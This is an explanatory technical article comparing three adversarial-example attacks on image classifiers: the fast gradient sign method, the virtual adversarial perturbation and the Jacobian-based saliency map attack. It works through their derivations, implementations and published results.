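# Saliency-map and virtual adversarial perturbations compared with the fast gradient sign method

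## Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method, 2013 to 2015

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while people still see the original content. Most research on adversarial examples deals with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and the attacks differ mainly in how they choose the alteration. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down. Two other methods followed in 2015. The virtual adversarial perturbation is a small change in the direction to which the model's output is most sensitive, and it can be found without knowing the correct class. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels,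 unlike FGSM, but changes them a lot.

### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each one is a list x of 784 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three values per pixel, which gives 3,072 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, another standard set. The network turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores z₁, …, z_k are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

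p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the largest.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given image. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, J(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where θ is the network's weights, x is the image, y is the correct label and p_y is the probability the model gives that label. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the weights are then adjusted to lower the loss. The same algorithm can hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the pixels instead. This gives the input gradient ∇ₓJ, whose i-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i gets brighter. An attacker can use this gradient to change the pixels in a direction that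 raises the loss.

Computing that gradient requires the model's architecture and weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. The definition used by NIST (2025), the American standards agency, also requires the attacker to know the training data. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST says the case is studied because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

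A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the untargeted attack as weaker because an attacker can run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original input.

### Three sizes of change

"Small" needs a definition before anyone can look for the most damaging small change. Carlini and Wagner list the three measures in common use:

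- The L0 size is the number of pixels (or, more generally, features) that differ at all.
- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others change too.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can disagree badly about which of two perturbations is larger. If an attacker moves all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1, the L0 size is 784, the L2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, and the L-infinity size is 0.1. If the attacker instead flips one pixel from 0 to 1, all three sizes are 1. The second change is much smaller by L0 and L2 but ten times larger by L-infinity. As Carlini and Wagner concede, none of the three perfectly measures what people notice. The choice among them largely determines what an attack looks like, and FGSM's form follows from L-infinity.

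### The discovery of 2013

Researchers had shown as early as 2004 that small edits could get past the linear classifiers in spam filters, but finding a similar weakness in deep networks was a surprise. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change r of smallest L2 size that would make a network assign the image x + r to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel inside its valid range. They solved this approximately with the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS, which they had to rerun with different weightings of size against loss. The method worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples".

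Adversarial perturbations cause far more errors than random noise of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two small MNIST networks to zero with changes whose root-mean-square size was about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in the same networks. Even when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, the networks classified about half of them correctly.

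Adversarial images made to fool one model also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair of models, and some fooled networks trained on a different training set. This transfer is hard to explain if each network has its own random flaws. Szegedy and colleagues nonetheless described the examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom find.

### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

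Goodfellow and colleagues started from the opposite idea, that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A simple linear model scores an image with a weighted sum of its pixels, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes w·x + w·η, so the attacker wants to make w·η as large as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε.

The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on the changes to the others. Pixel i contributes w_i η_i to the shift. Raising the pixel by the full ε when w_i is positive, or lowering it by the full ε when w_i is negative, gives the largest possible contribution, ε|w_i|. The best change is therefore η = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the weight is zero), and the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

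In a linear score with 784 weights, each of absolute size 0.05, changing every pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign adds only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per pixel. Together, these changes shift the score by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the score feeds a logistic function, as in a two-class model, a shift from −1.96 to +1.96 raises the probability of the second class from about 12% to about 88%. The shift is this large because the changes align with the weights. If the attacker chose the 784 signs at random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.14, which is 28 times smaller.

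In general the shift is εmn, for n pixels and an average absolute weight of m. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it can grow linearly with the number of pixels while the L-infinity size of the perturbation stays fixed, which holds if m is constant. In practice larger inputs tend to come with smaller weights, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before training, the sum corresponding to mn grows only as the square root of the input dimension. Vulnerability still increases with image size, but more slowly than the original argument suggests.

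A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but near a given image a straight-line approximation may serve:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The loss now plays the part of the score and the gradient plays the part of the weights. The same reasoning gives η = ε sign(∇ₓJ), and the adversarial image is

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

In practice, the attacker then clips any pixel value that falls outside the valid range. The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. It is untargeted because it only increases the loss on the correct label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes a targeted version, which replaces y with the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

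For a two-class linear model such as logistic regression, the formula is exact, and no other change within ε increases the loss more. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, because the linear approximation may fail before the step is complete. Even if the loss rises, the network may still assign the correct label. Carlini and Wagner note that the method was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

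### What the first tests found

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method on several kinds of model, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions, so the network is piecewise linear. An RBF network is highly nonlinear because its units respond only near particular points.

| Data | Model | ε | Error rate | Average confidence in the errors |
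|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
| MNIST | shallow softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | shallow RBF | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On unaltered images, the logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6%, and a maxout network of this kind had one of about 0.9%. The ε values for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are on different scales. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the full brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this choice by arguing that the digits are close to pure black and white and stay readable. They had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 there is not a tenth of the range.

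For ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes, the original evidence is a single famous example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A single example doesn't give an error rate. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues reported that FGSM's top-1 error on ImageNet (the share of images whose first-choice label is wrong) was about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32 on a scale of 0 to 255.

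Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of so crude a method as evidence that linearity causes adversarial examples, and the RBF network's very low confidence in its mistakes fits their view. Later work has weakened the case. If the theory were right, an image and its FGSM version should lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they do not. The function bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so this result alone may not refute the theory. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found no consensus on the mechanism and proposed that the way networks pack many features into few dimensions is a major cause. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in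 *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that adversarial examples arise because the set of images that a network confidently assigns to any one class fills so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to it. The FGSM formula does not depend on which explanation is right, because it needs the loss to slope upwards along the step, whatever the reason.

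### Adversarial training

A cheap attack also made a defence affordable. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but L-BFGS was too slow for this to be practical on any scale. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with an average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

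They set α to 0.5 and never tuned it. The adversarial image keeps the correct label y, so the model learns to give the same answer for the original and adversarial images. Because the weights change during training, this original form of adversarial training has to rerun the attack against the current model at each step.

On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on clean images from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, which had overfitted and reached 1.14% without adversarial training, averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. Error on FGSM examples fell much more, from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving that rate at 86% to 90%, for the same reason that signs chosen by coin toss have so little effect in the linear example. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial image, its average confidence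 was still 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate measures resistance to the attack used in training and is little evidence of resistance to stronger ones.

### The choices built into FGSM

FGSM computes its loss against a particular answer, so the attacker, or the person training a network, must supply a label y. It therefore cannot be used for adversarial training on unlabelled images. Using the true label can also distort a test of robustness. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images sometimes classified them more accurately than clean images, because a single step based on the true label leaves a regular pattern that a network can learn to recognise. They called this label leaking and recommended attacks that do not use the true label. The virtual adversarial perturbation needs no label, because it compares the model's output on the altered image with its output on the original.

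The method also takes only one step, using the gradient at the original image. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still names this as the method's main limitation, because a single step of fixed size leaves most of the permitted region unexplored. Later gradient attacks repeat the step many times. JSMA also iterates, recomputing the model's derivatives after each change to the image.

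Finally, FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, however little that pixel affects the loss. This is no disadvantage under an L-infinity limit, which restricts only the largest change to any pixel. It is inefficient under an L0 limit, which restricts the number of pixels changed, so an attacker does better to change a few influential pixels as much as possible. In the linear example above, changing 79 of the 784 pixels is enough to match the shift of 3.92, if each can move the full distance between 0 and 1.

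## July 2015: finding a model's most sensitive direction without a label

A group at Kyoto University wanted to train classifiers on unlabelled images, which are cheap and plentiful but which FGSM cannot use for training. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) replaced the correct label with the model's own current output and looked for the small change to the image that alters this output most. They called it the virtual adversarial perturbation. They designed it for training, but attack libraries later offered it as an attack too. The usual way of computing it gives the step a random sign, a flaw that matters much more in an attack than in training.

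### The model's output in place of the label

Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives at image x. After a change r the list becomes p(x + r), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two lists are:

D(r) = KL[p(x) ‖ p(x + r)] = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log( pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + r) )

The sum runs over the classes. D(r) is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. It is large when a class that had a substantial probability loses most of it. The virtual adversarial perturbation r_vadv is the r that maximises D(r) among all changes of L2 length at most ε.

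This definition uses no label. If p(x) put probability 1 on class y and 0 on every other class, D(r) would reduce to FGSM's loss, −log p_y(x + r). The difference is that FGSM compares the output at x + r with the true label, while D(r) compares it with the model's own output at x. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, call the model's output a "virtual" label that stands in for the unknown one. They argue that this substitution is reasonable when the model has seen enough labelled examples for its output to be close to the truth.

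The size limit differs as well. Under an L2 limit, unlike FGSM's L-infinity limit, it pays to move influential pixels further than others.

The value of D at the worst-case change measures how smooth the model is around x. The 2015 paper defines local distributional smoothness (LDS) as −D(r_vadv), which is at most zero and approaches zero as the model gets smoother. In 2017 Miyato and colleagues dropped the minus sign but kept the name, so a high LDS in the later paper means a less smooth model.

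### Why FGSM's step gives nothing here

FGSM uses the gradient of the loss at the original image, but the gradient of D is zero there. D is smooth, never negative, and equal to zero at r = 0, so r = 0 is a minimum. The FGSM perturbation ε sign(∇D) is therefore zero for every pixel, and the image doesn't change.

The gradients used in FGSM also show why the gradient of D is zero at r = 0. Let gᵢ be the input gradient of the loss computed as if class i were the correct label. At r = 0, the gradient of D is the average of the gᵢ, weighted by the probabilities pᵢ(x). This average is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 for every image. For example, if a two-class model gives the first class a probability of 0.88, the gradient for the second class is about seven times as long as the gradient for the first and points the opposite way, but its weight is about a seventh of the first's,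 so the two cancel. FGSM avoids this cancellation because it uses only the gᵢ for the labelled class.

### From curvature to a direction

With the slope gone, the first surviving term of the Taylor expansion is the second-order one:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian of D at r = 0, the table of D's second derivatives for every pair of pixels. It describes how sharply D curves upwards in each direction.

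The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions that H stretches without turning, by factors called eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. If c₁, c₂, … are the components of r along them, then

rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

and the limit on the length of r reads c₁² + c₂² + … ≤ ε². Each unit of this budget earns most when it goes to the first component. The best r therefore has length ε and lies along the dominant eigenvector u, the one with the largest eigenvalue, and the resulting divergence is about ½ε²λ₁.

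Finding u directly takes a lot of computation. H has 784 × 784 entries, about 615,000, for an MNIST digit and more than 9 million for a CIFAR-10 image, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Miyato and colleagues used two standard approximations instead.

The first is power iteration, which starts from a random vector d of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the component along u more than any other, so d turns towards u unless it started exactly perpendicular to u.

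The second approximation avoids building H at all. Power iteration needs only the product Hd, which is the rate at which the gradient of D changes as r moves in the direction d. A finite difference estimates this rate from two nearby points:

Hd ≈ [∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)] / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

where ξ is a very small number. The zero gradient, which ruled out FGSM's step, is helpful here because it removes one of the two terms. An exact method for computing Hd has existed since 1994, but Miyato and colleagues passed it over because it was awkward to implement in some of the deep-learning software of 2015.

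With a single iteration, the whole procedure is short:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute g = ∇D(ξd), the gradient of the divergence at a point displaced very slightly from the image.
3. Return r = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

Step 3 has the same form as an FGSM step under an L2 limit, which rescales the loss gradient to length ε instead of taking its signs. The method needs only one more forward pass than FGSM, because it runs the network at both x and x + ξd. Each further iteration adds one forward and one backward pass.

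### Why one iteration is often enough

A random direction in 784 dimensions is a poor start, since its component along any given direction is typically about 1/28 of its length. Multiplying it by H once improves it a great deal. H is the Fisher information matrix taken with respect to the image. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, note that it has fewer nonzero eigenvalues than the model has classes. A ten-class model of MNIST digits has at most nine, so the quadratic approximation predicts no effect on the output in at least 775 mutually perpendicular directions. A single multiplication removes the random vector's components along all of these.

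The remaining angle between d and u depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalues. Suppose only two eigenvalues matter and d starts with equal components along their eigenvectors. If λ₁ is ten times λ₂, one multiplication brings d to within 6 degrees of u. If λ₁ is only twice λ₂, the angle is about 27 degrees after one multiplication and 14 after two.

In the 2017 experiments, the divergence rose sharply from zero iterations to one, then levelled off. Networks trained with one, two or four iterations had almost the same test error. Miyato and colleagues inferred that λ₁ was much larger than λ₂ in their networks, but warned that this need not hold for other data and models. Practitioners have mostly used one step anyway. TensorFlow's settings for this kind of training, *nsl.configs.VirtualAdvConfig*, default to one step. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation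 Recognition* (2026) applies the same derivation to radio signals, also with one step.

### The perturbation as an attack in CleverHans

CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, offers the method under the name VirtualAdversarialMethod. Its defaults are a step length `eps` of 2.0, a finite-difference size `xi` of 10⁻⁶, one iteration and no clipping. The user supplies a model and a batch of images, and the code does the following:

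1. `d = tf.random_normal(...)` draws Gaussian noise in the shape of the images.
2. `d = xi * l2_batch_normalize(d)` rescales the noise for each image to L2 length 1 and then shrinks it to length `xi`.
3. `logits_d = model.get_logits(x + d)` runs the network on the very slightly displaced images.
4. `kl = kl_with_logits(logits, logits_d)` computes the KL divergence between the original outputs and the displaced ones.
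5. `Hd = tf.gradients(kl, d)[0]` differentiates this divergence with respect to the displacement. The name is apt, since the result is Hd up to a scale factor that the next rescaling removes.
6. `d = tf.stop_gradient(Hd)` makes the result the new d and marks it as a constant, so that a later training step will not differentiate through it. If the user has asked for more iterations, the code returns to the second line.
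7. `d = eps * l2_batch_normalize(d)` rescales the final direction to length `eps`.
8. `adv_x = x + d` adds it to the image. Clipping to the valid pixel range follows only if the user has set both a minimum and a maximum.

Extra iterations refine the direction at the original image, and the attack still takes one step of length `eps`, whereas iterative gradient attacks move the image several times. Foolbox, another attack library, has an equivalent attack, listed as untargeted, with the same `xi`, but the user must choose the number of iterations.

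An `eps` of 2.0 is a modest step on MNIST, since it would change each of the 784 pixels by only about 0.07 if spread evenly. An FGSM step with ε = 0.25 has an L2 length of up to 7, so comparing the two attacks at these settings would mostly measure the difference in perturbation size. The value of 2.0 probably comes from training, where it was the best setting for MNIST in the 2017 experiments.

The default `xi` may be too small. On an MNIST digit it changes a typical pixel by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. CleverHans uses 32-bit numbers, which are spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart between 0.5 and 1, so rounding removes much of the change to bright pixels. Black pixels are unaffected, and the attack may well work despite the loss, but a smaller `xi` is not necessarily more accurate.

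None of these lines contains a label, and none checks whether the step has lowered or raised the model's confidence in its prediction.

### A coin toss over the sign

The expression ½ rᵀHr has the same value for r and −r, so if u is the best direction under the quadratic approximation, −u is equally good. The consequences can be worked out by hand for a two-class logistic model.

Let the score be s = w·x + b and the probability of the first class p = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A change r shifts the score by w·r. Writing out the divergence and differentiating it gives

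∇D(r) = [σ(s + w·r) − σ(s)] w

The bracket is zero at r = 0, as it should be. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian,

H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ

whose only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the direction of w. For one iteration from a random d, the gradient is [σ(s + ξ w·d) − σ(s)] w. The bracket is positive if w·d is positive and negative if w·d is negative. After rescaling, the perturbation is exactly +εw/‖w‖ in the first case and −εw/‖w‖ in the second.

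One iteration therefore always finds the right line, but which way the image moves along it depends on the sign of w·d, where d is the random start. Because d is Gaussian noise, w·d is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half the steps therefore move the image towards the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely, and the other half move it away and raise the model's confidence in its current prediction.

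Let w have length 1, the score be 2 and ε be 3. The model initially assigns the first class a probability of 0.88.

| Direction of the step | New score | New probability of the first class | Exact divergence | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the boundary | −1 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Away from the boundary | 5 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The step towards the boundary changes the predicted class, and the step away raises the probability of the initial prediction to nearly 1. The original definition maximises the exact divergence, so only the step towards the boundary is the virtual adversarial perturbation. The two steps tie only because of the quadratic estimate. Miyato and colleagues' approximate formula for the LDS of logistic regression, −½ p(1 − p) ε²‖w‖², gives −0.47 in this example, while the true value is −0.83.

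More iterations do not change the sign. The second one would start from +w/‖w‖ or −w/‖w‖ and return the same vector. H has no negative eigenvalues in deep networks either, so multiplying by H never reverses a vector's component along u. As long as the finite difference is accurate, the final step has the same sign along u as the random start.

### Choosing between the two directions

The obvious remedy is to try both. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, compute the exact divergence at x + r and at x − r and keep whichever is larger. This costs two forward passes and still needs no label. For the two-class logistic model they prove that, when ε is small enough, the larger divergence lies on the side of the boundary. Their proof goes one term further in the Taylor expansion. If p is above ½, the divergence towards the boundary exceeds the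 divergence away from it by about

⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ε³‖w‖³

The difference depends on the cube of ε, so the quadratic estimate misses it. In this model the inequality holds for steps of any length, because the gap between the two exact divergences keeps widening as ε grows. In the example above, trying both signs leads to the step with a divergence of 0.83.

The guarantee holds only partly for deep networks. Kim and colleagues extend it to regions where the network is linear and following its gradient leads to the boundary, but they concede that elsewhere the direction of largest divergence can point away from the boundary. Small local wiggles in the class probabilities are enough to cause this.

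Tron and colleagues keep whichever of the two signs lowers the probability of the original class more. This test also needs no label when the original class is the model's own prediction on the unaltered image. It seems the more natural test for an untargeted attack, which aims to change that prediction.

### The attack built on Fisher information

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned the same mathematics into an explicit attack, which they call the one-step spectral attack (OSSA). They too maximise the KL divergence under an L2 limit and arrive at the dominant eigenvector of a matrix, which they write in terms of the class gradients gᵢ:

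G = Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

For the KL divergence, Zhao and colleagues' matrix G equals the matrix in the 2015 paper. They say the two matrices differ, but they also describe G as the Hessian of that divergence.

The computation differs. OSSA calculates the product of G with a vector η as Σᵢ pᵢ (gᵢ·η) gᵢ, which needs a gradient for every class but no finite difference, and it repeats the multiplication until η settles. This is practical with ten classes. On ILSVRC-2012, the thousand-class version of ImageNet, power iteration took about 48 seconds. Zhao and colleagues cut this to about 3 seconds by sampling classes at random, with about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. To settle the sign, OSSA finally checks the loss on the correct label and reverses the perturbation if the loss has not risen, which requires a label again.

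Zhao and colleagues compared OSSA with the fast gradient method (FGM), the variant of FGSM that follows the loss gradient itself instead of its signs. For each image, they searched for the shortest step that fooled the model.

| Data | Network | Mean shortest L2 step, FGM | Mean shortest L2 step, OSSA | Fooling rate, FGM | Fooling rate, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
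| CIFAR-10 | shortened VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ILSVRC-2012 | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

OSSA fooled the network slightly more often on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and both methods fooled it every time on ILSVRC-2012. OSSA also needed a shorter average step on all three datasets, by 15% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ILSVRC-2012. The algebra suggests why the advantage can be so small. When a model is confident in its answer and has one serious rival class, the loss gradient and the dominant eigenvector lie along almost the same line, the one that raises the rival's logit fastest relative to the winner's. The eigenvector can do noticeably better only when there are several rivals whose logits rise fastest in different directions, and that may not be common enough to justify the extra computation.

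Across 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the length of the shortest step that fooled the model decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. This is partly expected because the eigenvalue in the logistic model is p(1 − p)‖w‖², which is largest at the decision boundary, where p = 1/2. Zhao and colleagues also trained a detector of adversarial images on the 20 largest eigenvalues, and it beat two earlier detection methods in most of their tests.

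Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between networks on MNIST with steps of length 2. Perturbations made on ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average, while perturbations made on adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. They had no firm explanation for the difference. Every network in this test had a 100% error rate on its own perturbations, but in the main experiment OSSA needed a slightly longer step to fool LeNet-5 on 90% of images. The transfer rates may therefore count only images that had already fooled the source network.

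Tron and colleagues improved on OSSA by splitting the step in two. The attack moves part of the allowed distance along the dominant eigenvector, recomputes the matrix at the new point and moves the remaining distance along the eigenvector found there. On MNIST this caused more misclassifications than a single step did. The gain was small for short steps, where a straight line is already a good approximation, and largest for steps of medium length. For very long steps, neither approximation was accurate.

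### Attacking without a label

The CleverHans attack and its corrected versions with both signs don't need labels, so an attacker can run them on any images. This is a limited advantage against an ordinary classifier, because the attacker can also use the model's predicted class as y and take a plain gradient step. In any two-class model, that step lies along the same line as the virtual adversarial perturbation, always points in the direction that lowers the predicted class's probability, and needs one fewer forward pass.

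The advantage is larger where there are no classes at all. The derivation requires only a measure of difference that is smallest when nothing has changed, and the KL divergence is one of many. *Cosine-Distance Virtual Adversarial Training for Semi-Supervised Speaker-Discriminative Acoustic Embeddings* (2020) takes a network that turns a voice recording into a vector and finds the perturbation that most changes the vector's direction. It uses the same method, power iteration on the Hessian, and needs neither labels nor class probabilities.

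The power method can also be generalised to limits other than L2. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses such a version to look for one pattern that strongly disturbs a network's inner layers on every image in a set. With an L-infinity limit, the method's rescaling step amounts to taking signs, as in FGSM.

The label-free objective rewards a large change in the model's output, whether or not that change causes a mistake. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. One perturbation would change these to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The first has a divergence of 0.64 but leaves the predicted class unchanged. The second changes the predicted class but has a divergence of only 0.06, so maximising divergence selects the first. If the model has misclassified the original image, a perturbation that changes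 the predicted class may well correct the error.

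## November 2015: how the saliency map attack chooses pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), first posted online in November 2015, presented the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA changes a few pixels completely and aims for one chosen wrong class, whereas the virtual adversarial perturbation spreads a small change over the whole image and doesn't steer it towards any particular class. The attacker needs to know the network's architecture and weights but not its training data, which NIST's definition of a white-box attack also assumes the attacker knows.

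### The forward derivative

FGSM works from a single list of numbers, the input gradient. JSMA works from a table. Let f₁, …, f_k be the model's outputs, one per class. The entry for pixel i and class j is

∂f_j / ∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output for class j rises as pixel i gets brighter. Such a table is a Jacobian, and Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative. For an MNIST digit and ten classes it has 7,840 entries.

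"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" introduces the idea with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The network is trained to round its inputs and compute their logical AND, so it should output 1 only when both inputs round to 1. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) but 0.95 at (1, 0.43), even though 0.43 still rounds to 0 and the correct output is still 0. A plot of the derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp ridge in this region and is almost flat wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker can therefore use the derivative to find where a small change to the input will affect the output most and avoid regions where it will have little effect.

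"Forward" refers to the order of the computation. The method first differentiates the first hidden layer with respect to a pixel, then computes each later layer's derivative from the previous layer's, multiplying by the weights between the two layers and by the slope of the activation function. Backpropagation applies the same chain rule starting from the output and gives the same table. It takes less computation for a classifier, which has far more pixels than classes. The code in *Jacobian Based Saliency Map implementation*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, fills the MNIST table with ten backward passes, one for each class, whereas FGSM needs one.

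The table and the loss gradient are closely related. If the outputs are the logits z_j, and p_j are the probabilities that softmax makes from them, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for label y is

∇J(x, y) = Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y

FGSM's gradient is thus one weighted sum of the table's ten columns. The table lists the columns separately, so an attacker can combine them in other ways.

### Which pixels to raise and which to lower

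Suppose the attacker wants the model to assign class t. JSMA reduces the ten derivatives of each pixel to two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂f_t / ∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σ ∂f_j / ∂xᵢ, summed over every class j except t

The first is the pixel's effect on the target class, and the second is its combined effect on all the others. Raising a pixel is useful if it increases the target's output and decreases the rest, so the saliency map for raising pixels has two conditions:

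S⁺(i) = aᵢ|bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise

A pixel that fails either condition scores zero. The others score a × |b|, which favours pixels that substantially raise the target class and lower the rest. A pixel with a = 6 and b = −1 scores 6, while one with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9. The second condition applies only to the sum over the other classes, so a pixel can still pass even if it raises one of them considerably, as long as it lowers the others by more.

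The counterpart for lowering pixels reverses both inequalities:

S⁻(i) = |aᵢ|bᵢ if aᵢ < 0 and bᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here, brightening the pixel would lower the target class's score and raise the other classes' scores, so darkening it does the reverse. An attacker runs JSMA with one map or the other, so each run either only brightens pixels or only darkens them.

### Why the search runs over pairs

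Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues add the derivatives of two pixels and apply the conditions to the sums. In their example, the first pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes. It would greatly help the target but narrowly fails the second condition. The second pixel's values are −0.5 and −6. It would greatly lower the other classes but fails the first condition because it also slightly lowers the target. Together the pixels give a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions and scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

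Pairing pixels only makes the conditions easier to meet. The score for a pair is a sum of entries from an existing table, so it doesn't capture how the two pixels interact. Larger groups would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from about 307,000 pairs of pixels in an MNIST digit to about 80 million triples.

### The loop, step by step

The attack starts with the original image and a search set that contains every pixel. It then repeats the following steps:

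1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search set and select the pair with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both pixels, keeping them within the valid range.
4. Remove from the search set any changed pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Run the network on the new image.

The loop succeeds when the model assigns the target class, and fails when it reaches the maximum number of steps or the search set is empty. The original pseudocode doesn't cover the case where pixels remain but no pair passes both conditions. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Wiyatno and Xu (2018) stop the search in that case in their variant.

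The attacker sets θ, the change to each selected pixel, and Υ, the largest share of pixels that the attack may change. The main experiments used a θ of +1, which turns any pixel fully white, because smaller or negative values led to more changed pixels. A white pixel leaves the search set at once, so no pixel changes twice. The distortion limit Υ was 14.5%, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each on an MNIST digit, or at most 112 changed pixels. Raising the limit further hardly increased the success rate, and human volunteers began to misread the digits at close to this level of distortion.

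### Logits or probabilities

The outputs f_j could be either the logits or the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues defined the map with probabilities but used the logits in their experiments. They explained that softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made the map less accurate. Carlini and Wagner later named the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F.

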